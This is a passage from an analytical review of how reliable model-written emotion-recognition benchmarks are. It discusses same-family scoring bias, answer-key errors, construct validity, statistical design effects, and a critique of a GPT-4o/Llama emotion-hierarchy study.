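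Zheng and colleagues warn that a negative figure may only mean that a family writes harder questions. Models answered about 86% of Claude's questions correctly on average, compared with about 89% of the other writers' questions, so difficulty accounts for roughly 3 of the 9 points in Claude's result. The ratio that Yuan and colleagues used would have corrected for this difference in difficulty.

A more important difference is that Zheng and colleagues had already removed the items flagged as faulty, including 11% of the English theory-of-mind items and 16% of the Chinese ones, the highest share in any of their nine sets. If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, little of it should remain after this step. Without the step, the family effects might have been larger.

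The questions in *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) ask whether a software version satisfies a stated requirement, such as "2.0 or later, but below 3". Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed the questions, and the researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and used software to work out the correct ones. Five of the six tested models scored 3 to 10 points higher on their own family's questions, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The sixth, a Gemini model, scored 14 points lower on its own family's questions, and that difference was statistically significant. Averaged by family, the advantage was about −1 point.

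These results are consistent with a small advantage when a model doesn't set the answer key, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Each family contributed only 60 questions, so an advantage would have to be about 12 points to stand out from chance.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to starting from an emotion word. In most of its tasks, one model writes a passage containing a deliberate error, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest, and the tested model has to find it. The correct answer is therefore set when the passage is written. Four models wrote tests this way, and none came first on the final version of its own test.

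But the final version was biased toward problems that the writer model gets wrong. Whenever a copy of the writer model solved a problem, the researchers had the writer make it harder, and they usually stopped when the copy failed. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came first on the original version of its own test, with 92.4%, and fourth on the harder version, with 51.4%.

The original versions are a fairer measure. On those, the four writers averaged 89.5% on their own tests and 87.9% on one another's, an advantage of 1.6 points. On the harder versions, they scored 0.5 points lower on their own tests. This is some evidence that self-bias is small when the correct answer is something the writer was told to put in the text, as with an intended label, although a contradiction is easier to plant correctly than an emotion.

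An average near zero can also hide large effects on individual models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests models on tasks that require them to use external software. On average, models scored 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family, but the differences ranged from +28.2 points for GPT-5.4 mini to −19.0 for MiniMax M3. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. Its overall score of 50.3% put it in second place, but without its own family's tasks it would have been level with the third-place model. Some of these differences may come from how hard each family's tasks were, or from chance.

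*MultivationBench* (2026), the study closest to emotion, tests whether models can work out people's motives. Models from the families that helped to build it scored 5.9 points higher than the others. A language model had written only some of the tasks, and the related models had no detectable extra advantage on those, so their higher scores probably came from greater ability rather than self-bias. The 5.9-point gap alone would not have shown which was the cause.

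### Evidence from web search

Researchers who evaluate search systems face a similar problem. They need a set of queries and a judgment of how relevant each document is to each query, and they increasingly use language models to produce both. In *GenTREC* (2025), a model supplies the documents and the relevance judgments but not the queries. The paper cites earlier work in which model-written queries and judgments gave results comparable to those from traditional test sets.

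In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) looked for bias in one such set. Of its 82 queries, people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18 and T5, an older model, wrote 13. Both people and GPT-4 had judged the documents, so the researchers could compare search systems built on GPT models with other systems under both kinds of judge.

GPT-4's judgments gave every kind of system higher scores than people's judgments did. On one common measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1, the general increase was 0.069, and systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.032. On a second measure, the general increase was 0.207 and the extra gain for GPT systems was 0.018, which was not statistically significant. The extra gain was less than half the general increase on both measures. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for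 a system's absolute score than for its position relative to others.

The same could happen with emotion recognition. If a writer model produces obvious scenarios, every tested model will get a high score, whether or not it is related to the writer model. A comparison of the models might still be roughly fair, but a claim that they recognise emotions 90% of the time would be wrong.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found even less favouritism. Its judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not rate documents as noticeably more relevant after a model from the same family had rewritten them. This suggests that a familiar style alone has little effect, as Yuan and colleagues also found. But both search studies are narrow, because Rahmani and colleagues used a single test set and *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* tested one combination of judge and rewriter.

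### What to expect for emotion

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* used GPT-4o to write emotional scenarios and Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotions. With only one writer and one tested model, there is no way to tell how much of the score depends on the pairing. Until someone has several models write emotion tests and take each other's tests, the best available evidence comes from other fields, grouped here by who decides the correct answers. The figures below assume that models score about 70% on average.

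| Who sets the key | Closest evidence | Rough average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| People | Style and subject matter in Yuan and colleagues' study | 1 to 3 points |
| The researchers' instruction to the writer model | Original tests in Yoa and colleagues' study | About 2 points |
| The writer model | Whole tests in Yuan and colleagues' study | 4 to 10 points |

The figures in the last two rows could easily be too low for emotion, because wrong answer keys are harder to find there than in mathematics, where another model can catch many of the mistakes. Models from different developers can agree on an emotion that most people would not choose, so a researcher has to ask several readers.

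Even people may struggle to check answer keys one at a time. Zheng and colleagues had two people rate 146 of their items, drawn from all subjects. The two nearly always agreed about whether an item had a fatal flaw, mainly because few items had one. When they rated how correct the key was on a five-point scale, their agreement was close to chance (0.02, where 1 is perfect), probably partly because most ratings were high, which left little variation to agree on. Still, two people glancing over a set of emotion items would be unlikely to find most of the doubtful keys.

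Bias can also be larger when more keys are wrong. If 25% of the keys in an emotion test are wrong, a related model could gain considerably more than it would on the mathematics tests, where 12% are wrong.

The bias could also be smaller, for two reasons. Most emotion tests are in English, where the models' writing is less distinctive. Writer models tend to produce stereotyped scenarios. If nearly everyone would call a scenario sad, the answer key is right, and a related model gains nothing from sharing the writer's odd ideas about sadness.

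A lead of 30 points on a model-written emotion test is probably mostly real, but a lead of 5 points for a model related to the writer model could be entirely due to bias, at least if the writer model set the answer key. Researchers can't correct a score by subtracting the average advantage, because the same relationship to the writer model can raise one model's score by several points and leave another's unchanged or lower. They have to measure the bias for the specific models involved.

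## What model-written scenarios leave out

Suppose that people have checked every key in an emotion test, and that the tested model is unrelated to the writer model. The score can still mislead, because the test may cover only the easy part of recognising emotions. Here is an invented scenario about fear:

> Walking to her car late at night, Priya heard footsteps behind her. Her heart pounded, and her hands shook so badly that she dropped her keys.

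Hardly anyone would dispute the key. The next scenario is more restrained:

> The hospital rang while Teodor was making dinner. He thanked the doctor, wrote a date on the calendar, then went back to the potatoes and peeled the whole sack.

Teodor is probably afraid too, but the reader has to infer it from the call, the calendar and far too many potatoes. A third scenario depends on a custom:

> At the wedding, Mei's aunt told the whole table about Mei's promotion. Mei said that anyone could have done it and passed her aunt the fish.

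Mei may well be proud. A reader who doesn't know that her family expects modesty in reply to praise might choose shame.

A test made up of scenarios like Priya's could have a perfect answer key and still reveal little about how a model would interpret Teodor or Mei. It would have low construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. Such a test leaves out parts of the ability, such as reading restraint, mixed feelings and unfamiliar customs. It also gives answers away, since the pounding heart and shaking hands suggest fear even to a reader who ignores the footsteps.

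Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, covering many kinds of abilities. Language models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

Real feelings are often harder to classify than Priya's. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) uses posts in which people describe their own emotions. One writer feels guilty for being thankful that her sister's ectopic pregnancy happened before her sister's state banned abortion. A model asked for a scenario about guilt would probably not write this one.

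### Five tests taken by 467 people

Schlegel and colleagues made the most direct comparison between model-written and human-written emotion tests. They ran five studies with a total of 467 native English speakers from the United States and Britain. Participants in each study took one original test and a new version of it written by ChatGPT-4, without knowing that a model had written one of them.

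Only two of the five tests, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, require test-takers to identify what somebody feels. In the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), they identify which action would help most in an emotional situation. The other two tests are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) and cover regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's at work. The researchers used short versions of the STEU (19 items) and the STEM (18 items).

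| Test | Average score, original and new | Internal consistency, original and new | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 0.68, 0.47 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.27 |
| STEM | 0.69, 0.93 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.35 |
| GECo Regulation | 0.54, 0.65 | 0.76, 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GECo Management | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.43 | 0.42 |

Across all five studies, people scored 0.62 on the originals and 0.63 on the new versions. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter. The difference was within the limit they set, 0.2 standard deviations.

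Large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average. The new STEM was 24 percentage points easier than the original, and the new GEMOK-Blends was 21 points harder. The average size of the change across the five tests, regardless of direction, was 12 points. The average score on the new STEM was 93%, so the test does little to distinguish a skilled person from an ordinary one.

The new GEMOK-Blends might be harder because it requires finer judgments, but there are signs that some of its items are flawed. On several items, only a few people chose the keyed answer. Participants also rated the new scenarios as less clear than the originals (73.6 against 86.0 out of 100) and less realistic (75.7 against 81.7), whereas they rated the new versions of the other four tests as clearer.

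#### Do the items measure the same thing?

The internal consistency figures are values of Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether people who do well on some items also tend to do well on the others. It is near 0 when the items have nothing in common and 1 when they all rank people identically. For a test with *k* items and an average correlation of *r* between pairs of items, alpha is roughly

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

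The new STEU's alpha of 0.11 implies an average correlation of less than 0.01 between items, so getting one item right barely predicts getting another right. The original's alpha of 0.41 implies an average correlation of about 0.04, which is also weak. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.7. Schlegel and colleagues describe the gap between the two versions as significant, but after their correction for multiple comparisons the *p*-value is 0.098, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

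The new STEU's reliability is probably higher than its alpha of 0.11. In standard test theory, the correlation between two tests cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the alphas were accurate, the two versions could correlate at no more than √(0.41 × 0.11), or 0.21, but they correlated at 0.42. Alpha tends to be too low when items draw on different knowledge, as items about different emotions may. A study of 94 people also cannot estimate alpha precisely.

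The new GECo Regulation test has an alpha of 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.36 between items, up from 0.10 in the original. The items may measure the ability well, but the high alpha could also be a bad sign that many of them are nearly the same question.

A card-sorting task gives some support to the second explanation. Participants put scenarios with similar content into piles, so more piles mean more variety. On average, they made 7.41 piles for the original GECo Regulation test and 6.27 for the new one. Over all five tests, the averages were 6.87 and 6.44, a small but statistically significant drop. The two versions of the STEU were about equally varied. The task mainly measures variety of content, so a set with scenarios about weddings, offices and hospitals could score as varied even if it presented fear in the same way every time.

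#### How similar are the two versions?

The average correlation between versions was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.21, so people's scores on one version account for about a fifth of the variation in their scores on the other.

Schlegel and colleagues call this correlation strong and take it as a sign that the versions measure similar abilities. They also note that the average differences in difficulty, clarity, realism and variety were small. They conclude that ChatGPT-4 can produce a useful first set of items, though not a finished test.

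The correlation of 0.46 understates the support for this favourable reading, at least for some tests, because unreliable tests cannot correlate highly even if they measure the same thing. Dividing each correlation by the maximum that the tests' alphas imply gives about 0.9 for both GECo tests, 0.66 for the STEM and 0.55 for GEMOK-Blends. These figures are rough, since the same calculation gives an impossible correlation of 2 for the STEU. The two versions of each GECo test therefore seem to measure nearly the same thing. The evidence is much weaker for GEMOK-Blends, one of the two tests that matter most for emotion recognition.

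Comparisons with other tests also slightly favour the originals. Vocabulary usually correlates with emotional ability, and for four of the five tests it correlated more strongly with scores on the original than with scores on the new version. The exception was the STEM, where neither version was clearly related to vocabulary. Scores on the original also correlated more strongly with scores on another emotional test in every study except the one on GECo Regulation, where there was no difference. On average, the originals correlated 0.24 with vocabulary and 0.32 with the other emotional test, compared with 0.14 and 0.24 for the new versions. None of these differences was significant, but their consistent direction suggests that the new versions measured emotional ability a little less well.

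### A good test for people may be a poor test for models

The five studies don't show how well the new tests work for language models, because only people took them. Even if an item separates people who understand an emotion from people who don't, a model might answer it correctly using a method no person would use.

On the original tests, how hard an item was for people only roughly predicted how hard it was for the models. Across 105 items, the share of people who answered an item correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers from the six models. The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

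*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example from moral judgment. People gave an average rating of 2.56 for how moral it is to always pay off one's debts before buying things for oneself. The researchers then changed the ending, so that the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. The human average fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. The first version alone would not have revealed this difference, because both people and the model approved. This is one item and a small model, but the same problem could go unnoticed in an emotion scenario.

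#### Valid items that are too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found that model-written items can satisfy human reviewers and still be easier for models than human-written ones. They studied reading comprehension, not emotion. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of two tests that people had made: CondaQA, about what follows from a negative statement, and DROP, about quantities mentioned in a passage. Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students compared samples of the old and new material, and often preferred the new. Five models then took both versions, with people supplying the keys for the new questions:

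| Model | CondaQA, original and new | DROP, original and new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7, 79.7 | 59.3, 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8, 84.1 | 61.7, 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4, 83.1 | 74.3, 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0, 81.4 | 50.5, 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7, 76.3 | 57.9, 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the new versions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last place to first. GPT-4o and the writer model, GPT-4 Turbo, are both from OpenAI, so self-bias could explain some of these changes. It can't explain all of them, because GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3 points on the test it had written.

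Llama was a partial exception. It gained almost nothing on CondaQA, and it did worse on the new version (36.4 against 51.2) when it had to answer a question correctly for all four variants of a passage.

Gill and colleagues suggest that the new questions contain regular patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. The human-written CondaQA questions were also much longer. Another possible cause is that the researchers kept only new questions on which at least two of three people agreed, which may have removed hard questions along with ambiguous ones.

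Emotion researchers face the same trade-off. Keeping only scenarios that most readers label the same way makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it may remove Teodor's scenario while keeping Priya's.

Basing the items on real material might help. *SHELF* (2026) cites work by Majurski and Matuszek in which model-written tests based on real documents reproduced the rankings from human-made tests. A scenario about an invented person isn't based on such a document, but a researcher could give the writer model someone's account of a real event.

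### Sameness in model-written stories

Studies of fiction suggest what a language model tends to leave out when it writes. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) collected 44 prompts from an online forum for amateur writers, along with stories people wrote for them, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. They compared the stories in sets of three, asking which of two was closer in plot to the third. People judged 100 of these sets, and automatic methods judged the rest. The main automatic method agreed with the human judgments 82% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (86%).

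For most models, when one of the two candidates came from the same model as the third story, it was the more similar one 80% to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the third story, another person's story was more similar to it than a model's only 30.8% of the time, which suggests that the models write something like an average of what people write.

A single human author also repeats themselves, and the STEU had only two authors. But different models also wrote stories similar to each other's, so comparing one model with many people doesn't fully explain the lack of variety. When the third story was by a model, a human-written candidate beat a model-written one only 9% to 17% of the time. Using several writer models would therefore add less variety than one might hope. Raising the temperature or telling the model what to avoid didn't help much either.

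Model-written stories also tend to be tidier and calmer. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in these stories were more likely to reach a definite conclusion, while most human-written stories left something about the characters unresolved. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters had closer and more positive relationships in model-written science fiction than in human-written science fiction.

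Model-written stories may, in general, be better described as muted than as positive. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model continue short stories from *The New Yorker* and used a program to label the emotion in each sentence. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human endings and 7.5% of the model's, while neutral sentences made up 29% of the human endings and 45% of the model's. The levels of sadness and warmth differed much less.

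The cause seems to be the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Before this training, the same model put conflict into about 47% of its sentences, more than twice the human share. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell by about 21 percentage points for *The New Yorker*, but by only 6 or 7 for two collections of less literary, amateur stories. The short, plain items in a psychological test are probably closer to the amateur stories, so a model may lose less when it imitates them.

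A researcher can also prevent some of this flattening by naming the emotion. A model prompted for 20 scenarios about anger will write 20 about anger, but the prompt doesn't determine whether the anger is obvious or restrained, or whether readers can predict it.

Asking a model to check the scenarios may not reveal the problem. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured the tension in stories by how well a model could predict their endings. Stories by leading models had the least tension of any group in the study, yet judge models rated these stories above professional fiction.

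#### Cues in emotional texts

*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) studied texts much closer to emotion scenarios. Six models wrote 60,000 tweets, each conveying one of ten categories, such as fear, trust or sarcasm, without using its name or a direct synonym. Programs trained to recognise emotions in human-written texts did poorly on the models' tweets, and vice versa.

This suggests that models and people signal emotions differently, in which case a high score on model-written scenarios might not carry over to human writing. But the human texts came from several existing collections, which differed from the models' tweets in subject matter and in how people had labelled them. Those differences could explain part of the result.

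*Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fairly simple program could sort most model-written emotional texts into their intended categories, though it had more trouble with closely related emotions. A clear scenario should be easy to classify, so this result doesn't prove that the texts are poor. But a test-taker might need to make broad distinctions, such as fear from joy, but seldom finer ones, such as fear from worry.

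### When generated scenarios match the originals

The best counterexample comes from moral psychology. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) started with a published set of one-sentence scenarios in which somebody breaks a moral or social rule. They used GPT-5-mini to expand the set to 1,325, and experts reviewed every new scenario. Then 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rated a sample of old and new scenarios from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong).

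The original human-written scenarios averaged 3.45 for strength and the model-written ones 3.31. In an equivalence test with a limit of 0.4 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on the scale, the difference was small enough to ignore (*p* = 0.033). This is good evidence that a model can match the average strength of human-written scenarios when experts check its work, but it depends on a generous limit. The same data would not have passed with the limit of 0.2 standard deviations that Schlegel and colleagues used.

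The comparison also covers only average wrongness. Yu and colleagues print five original scenarios about emotional cruelty beside five new ones. In the originals, people laugh at an amputee, a cancer patient and a girl who has forgotten her lines in a school play. In the new ones, they laugh at someone fumbling with groceries, smirk at a stranger who drops a phone and mutter about a passenger's clothes. The new scenarios are believable, but they are more alike and most seem milder.

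Much of this comes from the prompt, which called for strangers or minimal relationships and ruled out family, close friends and cruelty aimed at protected characteristics. Those rules kept the scenarios focused on one kind of wrong. In an emotion test, similar rules would remove the history between people that often determines what they feel.

Personality tests offer more support for model-written items. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Krumm and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 wrote an 11-item test of gregariousness. The full set fitted the expected pattern poorly, so the researchers used people's answers to choose three items to drop, and the remaining eight fitted acceptably. Scores on the shorter test correlated with people's descriptions of their own gregariousness at 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a human-written test.

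### Many items, little information

A large number of items can make a test look more precise than it is. Gandhi and colleagues' 1,280 items come from only 20 stories, with 64 per story. A model's answers to the items from one story are not independent, because a single mistake about how college admissions work in the story about Amy, for example, may lead to many wrong answers.

The design effect, a measure from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how much this matters:

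design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of items per story and *ρ* is the correlation between results on items from the same story. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated items that would be equally informative.

Suppose that *ρ* is 0.1. This is an assumed figure, not a measured one. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 63 = 7.3, and the effective sample size is 1,280 / 7.3, or about 175. The next table shows how the result depends on the assumption, with the approximate 95% margin of error for a model that scores 70%:

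| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,280 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 4.15 | 308 | ±5.1 points |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 175 | ±6.8 points |
| 0.3 | 19.9 | 64 | ±11 points |

At the same correlation of 0.1, the 160 text-only emotion items (eight per story) provide about as much information as 94 unrelated items, and the margin of error is about 9 points.

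Adding stories increases the effective sample size much more than adding items to each story. With *ρ* at 0.1, doubling the items per story would raise it only from 175 to 187, while spreading the original 1,280 items over 40 stories would raise it to 312.

These margins apply to one model's score. The gap between two models can be estimated more precisely if both tend to get the same stories wrong, because the stories' difficulty then largely cancels out. The margin for the gap depends on the correlation between the differences in the models' results, which may be lower than 0.1.

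*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the grouping. These errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, far more than 20 stories. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds problems with clustered errors on small tests and favours a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

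Giving a model the same test again doesn't add items or test-takers. When Schlegel and colleagues compared six models with people, they treated the models' 60 runs as 60 separate test-takers. This overstates how certain the comparison is, though the models' lead was so large that the conclusion probably stands.

With a template, researchers at least know which items share a story, but when a model writes every scenario from scratch, similar scenarios aren't labeled as such. Two scenarios about nervousness may have different names and settings, but if both people wipe their palms on their jeans before a presentation, a tested model will probably get both right or both wrong. The researcher will count them as two independent items unless somebody notices the resemblance.

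## A case in detail: GPT-4o writes the scenarios and Llama names the emotions

Okawa and colleagues first posted their study in July 2025, and ICML, a large machine learning conference, accepted it in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the scenarios, and most of the tested models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. A researcher might well choose this pairing to avoid circularity, because the two models come from different developers. But some of the study's claims depend on GPT-4o much more than others.

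### From probabilities to a tree

Some psychologists think that emotions form a hierarchy, in which a broad emotion such as joy branches into specific ones such as optimism. Okawa and colleagues wanted to know whether language models relate emotion words in the same way. They used the 5,000 sentences they had requested from GPT-4o without specifying any emotions, and 135 emotion words from a 1987 study by the psychologist Phillip Shaver and colleagues.

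After each sentence, the researchers added "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded the probability a model assigned to each emotion word as the next word. They tested GPT-2, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

An invented example with four sentences and three emotion words shows how the probabilities become a tree:

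| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She planted the tomatoes and bought forty jars. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The twins ran down the platform to meet her. | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| He danced around the kitchen with the dog. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| He packed his father's coats into boxes. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2.4** | **0.6** | **1** |

Multiplying the probabilities of joy and optimism for each sentence and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.34, which measures how often the two go together. Dividing 0.34 by the total for optimism gives 0.57, and by the total for joy gives 0.14.

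These two figures are conditional probabilities. Suppose the model names the emotion in the same random sentence twice. If its first answer is "optimism", its second will be "joy" 57% of the time, but if its first answer is "joy", its second will be "optimism" only 14% of the time. Joy is usually plausible where optimism is, but the reverse is not true, so optimism goes under joy.

In general, let *Yₙₐ* be the probability of emotion *a* after sentence *n*. Then

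*C*(*a*, *b*) = Σₙ *Yₙₐ* *Yₙᵦ* and *P*(*b* | *a*) = *C*(*a*, *b*) / Σᵢ *C*(*a*, *i*).

Emotion *a* goes under emotion *b* if *P*(*b* | *a*) exceeds both a chosen threshold and *P*(*a* | *b*). Okawa and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for some of their trees.

This method doesn't need an answer key, so a wrong key can't distort it. GPT-4o can still affect the trees through its choice of sentences. The two conditional probabilities for a pair of linked words have the same numerator, so the one with the smaller denominator is larger. As a result, the word with the higher total probability across all the sentences always goes on top.

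Suppose GPT-4o had added ten sentences about hopeful people, and Llama gave each of them 0.7 for optimism and 0.3 for joy. The totals would rise to 7.6 for optimism and 5.4 for joy. *P*(optimism | joy) would be 0.45 and *P*(joy | optimism) would be 0.32, so joy would now go under optimism, even though Llama's probabilities for the original sentences would be unchanged. Okawa and colleagues asked GPT-4o for diverse emotions but did not say how many sentences should express each one. The position of any single word in a tree may therefore reflect how often GPT-4o writes about each emotion.

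### Larger models, larger trees

The main claim about the trees is that they grow with the size of the model. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree, and Llama's trees became larger and deeper as the model grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. Okawa and colleagues measured this growth by adding up the depths of all the words in a tree, and the trend held at several thresholds.

This claim depends little on GPT-4o, because every model received the same 5,000 sentences. An odd mix of sentences could distort all the trees, but it would not obviously make the larger models' trees bigger.

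But some of the growth may simply come from larger models concentrating their probability on fewer words. If a model spread its probability evenly over the 135 words, every conditional probability would be 1/135, or 0.7%. No pair would reach a threshold of 0.3, so there would be no tree. A small model might therefore have a small tree because it spreads its probability over many words, even if it relates the emotions sensibly.

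The evidence is weaker that the trees become more human as the models grow. In their summary for the conference, Okawa and colleagues write that the trees "increasingly resemble" those proposed in psychology. They compared each Llama tree with an emotion wheel based on Shaver's study in two ways, by whether the same words fell into the same groups and by how many steps separated them:

| Model | Correlation for groups | Correlation for steps |
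|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Llama 70B | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 405B | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, so the trees resemble the wheel. But the resemblance is greatest for the middle model on both measures, and it also depends on the method. When the researchers applied a standard clustering technique to the models' internal representations, the hierarchies again became deeper with model size, but the groups differed from those in psychology. The researchers present this difference as an advantage of their own method.

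As a further test, the researchers built a tree of wine aromas. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each of 126 aroma words, and the tree, based on Llama 405B's probabilities, grouped the aromas much as a published wine wheel does. Here GPT-4o started from the aroma words, so its associations between aromas could have contributed to the groups.

### Naming the emotion that GPT-4o had in mind

The answer key also matters in the next experiment. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotion words, and that word served as the answer key. Llama 405B had to name the emotion in each of the 2,700 scenarios and gave the exact word for 15.2% of them.

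The researchers then sorted the words into six groups: sadness (37 words), joy (33), anger (29), fear (17), love (16) and surprise (3). Llama's answer fell into the right group 87.1% of the time. Always answering with a sadness word would score 27%.

Both scores come from the same answers, and neither is a good measure of how well Llama recognises emotions. The exact-word score is strict because the list contains words that are close in meaning, such as "joy" and "happiness", and GPT-4o may have written nearly identical scenarios for both. When Llama chose the right group, it also chose the exact word about 17% of the time, compared with roughly 4% for picking a word at random within the group. Llama evidently detected some differences between words in the same group, but nobody asked people to choose among all 135 words, so it is unknown how many a good reader could find.

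GPT-4o's quirks affect the group score much less, since a scenario written for "happiness" that conveys "joy" is still labeled with the right group. The score may also make Llama look better than it is, because a scenario of at least four sentences written to portray one emotion gives the reader many clues, and sadness is easy to tell from joy. The score shows that Llama and GPT-4o largely agree about broad emotions. People probably would too, but the study doesn't give their overall accuracy for comparison.

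### When a persona counts as an error

Okawa and colleagues also had Llama name the emotions under 26 personas, by adding phrases such as "As a low-income person, I think the emotion involved in this situation is" after each scenario. They report that Llama was less accurate when answering as a woman, a Black person, or someone with a low income or little education than as a man, a White person, or someone with a high income or a good education.

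Part of this result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's labels at all. The researchers counted how often two personas led Llama to different words for the same scenario:

| Personas compared | Different answers out of 2,700 |
|---|---|
| Man and woman | 419 (16%) |
| American and Asian | 531 (20%) |
| High and low income | 707 (26%) |
| Able-bodied and physically disabled | 744 (28%) |
| Aged 10 and aged 70 | 798 (30%) |

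The text stayed the same, so the persona must have changed the answers. Some changes may be trivial, such as from "joy" to "happiness". A control persona with no bearing on emotion, such as a left-handed person, would show how many answers change after any small change in wording.

Calling one of the two answers an error is a further step, and it relies entirely on the intended label. Suppose GPT-4o wrote this for "surprise" (an invented example, shorter than the real ones):

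> Dana found a letter from the landlord on the mat. The building had a new owner, and every lease would end in June. She read it twice and sat down on the stairs.

Llama answers "surprise" as a high-income person and gets the point, but answers "fear" as a low-income person and loses it. Yet many tenants with little money would be afraid. The score is the same whether Llama applied a crude stereotype or made a fair guess about how such a reader would feel.

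Physics of AI, the researchers' site about the project, calls it a significant bias that a quarter of emotions become frustration for the physically disabled persona. But it attributes the frequent answer "shame" for the Asian persona to the emphasis on shame in Confucian culture, which would make the answer at least partly accurate.

The differences in accuracy are also fairly small in some detailed comparisons. When Llama, answering as a White person, gave an anger word, GPT-4o had written the scenario for anger about 81% of the time. For two Black personas, the figure was 75% to 76%, mainly because Llama gave more anger words for sadness scenarios. When Llama gave a fear word, GPT-4o had written the scenario for fear 46% to 48% of the time for two low-income female personas and 53% to 57% of the time for three others. Okawa and colleagues conclude that the biases combine in the low-income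 Black female persona, which had the lowest accuracy of those they compared.

Comparisons between a persona and no persona are less reliable than comparisons between two personas. Without a persona, the prompt was "The emotion in this sentence is", so adding a persona also changed the rest of the wording. A drop in accuracy could come from either change.

Across the 26 personas, larger trees went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84. Okawa and colleagues take this to mean that a richer representation of how emotions relate leads to better recognition. A simpler explanation is that some personas make Llama overuse one word. If it answers "frustration" to a quarter of the scenarios, it will fail to match many of GPT-4o's labels, and fewer words will appear in the tree. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.48 with the average depth of the trees, which depends less on the number of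 words.

### Sixty people and three surprise scenarios

To compare Llama with people, the researchers picked one scenario at random for each of the 135 words and asked 60 people, recruited online, to choose among the six groups. Some of their answers differed from GPT-4o's labels in the same way as Llama's. Black participants and Black personas both tended to call fear scenarios anger, while women and female personas tended to call anger scenarios fear.

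This is evidence that the personas reflect something about how real readers interpret the scenarios, but it weakens the case for calling the answers errors. If most Black participants read a scenario as anger, then the persona's answer of "anger" matches the majority label for that group.

The groups were also small, with 37 White participants, 16 Black, four of mixed ethnicity and two Asian. The paper reports that Asian and Hispanic participants did better than White and Black ones, but two people are too few to support a claim about Asian readers, and the breakdown of participants doesn't list a Hispanic group. Among the participants, women were more accurate than men, but Llama was more accurate when answering as a man than as a woman.

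Surprise was the hardest emotion. Llama named it correctly 41.7% of the time without a persona, and usually answered "fear" when it was wrong. People named it correctly 56.4% of the time. Okawa and colleagues conclude that models struggle with surprise more than people do.

The human figure of 56.4% in this comparison comes from only three scenarios, because three of the 135 words belong to surprise and people saw one scenario per word. If everyone judged all three, there should be 180 answers. No whole number out of 180 gives 56.4%, but 101 out of 179 does, so one answer may be missing.

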